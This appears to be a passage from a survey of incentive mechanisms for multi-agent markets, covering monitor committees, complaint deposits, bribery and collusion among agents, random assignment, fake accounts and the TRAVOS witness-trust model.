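A member that condemns every case without checking it gains 19 tokens in 5% of cases and loses 1 in the other 95%, so it roughly breaks even. If honest members judge wrongly 10% of the time, each earns about 0.76 tokens per check. Honest checking therefore pays better, as long as the effort costs less than those tokens are worth.

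Committees need several agents to do the same work. The 2017 paper proposes to save effort by starting with five members and calling five more only if fewer than four of them agree. Here are the results if each member is wrong 10% of the time and the members' mistakes are independent:

| | One monitor | Committee of ten | Five, then five more if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad submissions accepted | 10% | 0.015% | 0.056% |
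| Good submissions rejected | 10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Average number of checks | 1 | 10 | 5.4 |

The paper reports that both arrangements keep both kinds of error below 0.05%, but that is true only of bad submissions judged by the full committee of ten. Good submissions are wrongly rejected more often than bad ones are wrongly accepted, because a tie counts as a rejection. The benefit would be smaller if committee members made the same mistakes.

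The committee's checks must also cost less in total than the submission is worth. If each check costs 0.05 and a submission is worth 1, a committee of 20 would use up the whole value. The submitter needs a reserve of tokens too, because it would lose about 190 if all ten members rejected a posting.

Paying members for agreement can also discourage an honest member from reporting something the others missed, since it loses a token if they outvote it. If every member always votes "acceptable", none gains by changing its vote alone. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members of such a community want the rules upheld, but they don't prove that it will.

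Requiring a deposit that is lost if a complaint fails has a similar effect. Suppose a successful complaint wins 30. A customer with an invented complaint has a 10% chance of success, so any deposit above about 3.3 makes the attempt unprofitable. A real victim with a 40% chance will still complain as long as the deposit is below 20. But a victim whose poor evidence gives it only a 10% chance will also stay silent.

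### Bribes and collusion

An offender might bribe a monitor to approve a bad posting. In the example with deliberate breaches, the monitor would give up a reward of 50 tokens, while the offender would gain at most 2 from getting the posting online, so a bribe is unlikely to be large enough. The scheme also gives agents no way to transfer tokens to each other, so the offender would have to pay in some other form.

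Agents in the same group don't need bribes to cover for each other. Assigning monitors at random makes it unlikely that one member will check another's work. In a market of 1,000 agents, a submitter from a group of 50 has a 4.9% chance of getting a monitor from its own group. If two monitors must both approve the posting, the chance that both come from the group is 0.24%, and with three monitors it is 0.011%. However, each added monitor requires another check, and the monitors have to share the reward.

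These figures assume that every agent is equally likely to be the monitor. If only half of all agents volunteer, and the whole group is among them, the chance that a single monitor comes from the group doubles. Random assignment may also pick an agent that lacks the expertise to judge the case.

A group of agents could stage breaches, with one member submitting a bad posting in the hope that another will find it and collect the 50-token reward. Alechina and colleagues answer that the agent that pays the reward is also chosen at random, so the group is as likely to pay as to collect. That holds only if the group's members are as likely as other agents to have the 50 tokens required to pay. A group whose members all keep low balances could collect rewards with less risk of having to pay them.

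An operator that makes the random choice could steer cases to agents it favors. In the 2018 design, the agents can instead draw lots through a protocol that no group can bias, provided messages arrive synchronously. If messages can arrive at any time, the protocol is safe only against groups of fewer than half the agents. Every agent also keeps a copy of the token accounts, and the system stops if two copies differ. No agent profits from a false entry, but a malicious agent could make one to halt the whole market. Protocols for reaching agreement despite some dishonest members can prevent this, but they require more messages.

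Fake accounts are a more serious threat. Newcomers start with no tokens, which stops an agent from posting for free by leaving and rejoining, but also makes every new account a volunteer. An owner that added 500 fake accounts to 1,000 genuine volunteers would carry out a third of all checks and collect some of the random fees. Random assignment therefore works only if the market limits how many accounts one owner can have, for example with Friedman and Resnick's certificates.

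### Discounting unreliable witnesses

Disputes also depend on witnesses who were neither chosen at random nor paid for accuracy. Patel and colleagues describe two ways to deal with false reports about a provider. One is to distrust reports that differ from the majority, which works only if most witnesses are honest. If one owner files the same false report from twelve accounts, a lone honest witness will look unreliable. The other, used by CONOISE-G's trust model, TRAVOS, is to judge each witness by how accurate its past reports were.

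Suppose a witness rates a provider at 0.9, and its record suggests a chance *ρ* that the rating is accurate. In a simplified version of TRAVOS that considers only averages, the adjusted rating is

$$0.5 + \rho\,(0.9 - 0.5)$$

If *ρ* is 0.9, the rating becomes 0.86, and if *ρ* is 0.3, it becomes 0.62. Finally, TRAVOS combines the adjusted reports. If it treats every witness as completely reliable, the result is the same as if the agent itself had dealt with the provider on all those occasions.

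Under TRAVOS, a witness that lies loses only its influence. The method is also better at exposing false praise than false accusations. An agent that buys from a bad provider because a witness praised it will find out that the praise was false, but if a trusted witness falsely rates a good provider at 0.1, the agent will probably avoid that provider and never learn that the rating was wrong. To detect false accusations, the agent could occasionally place a small order with a provider that others have criticised, though some of those orders will go badly.
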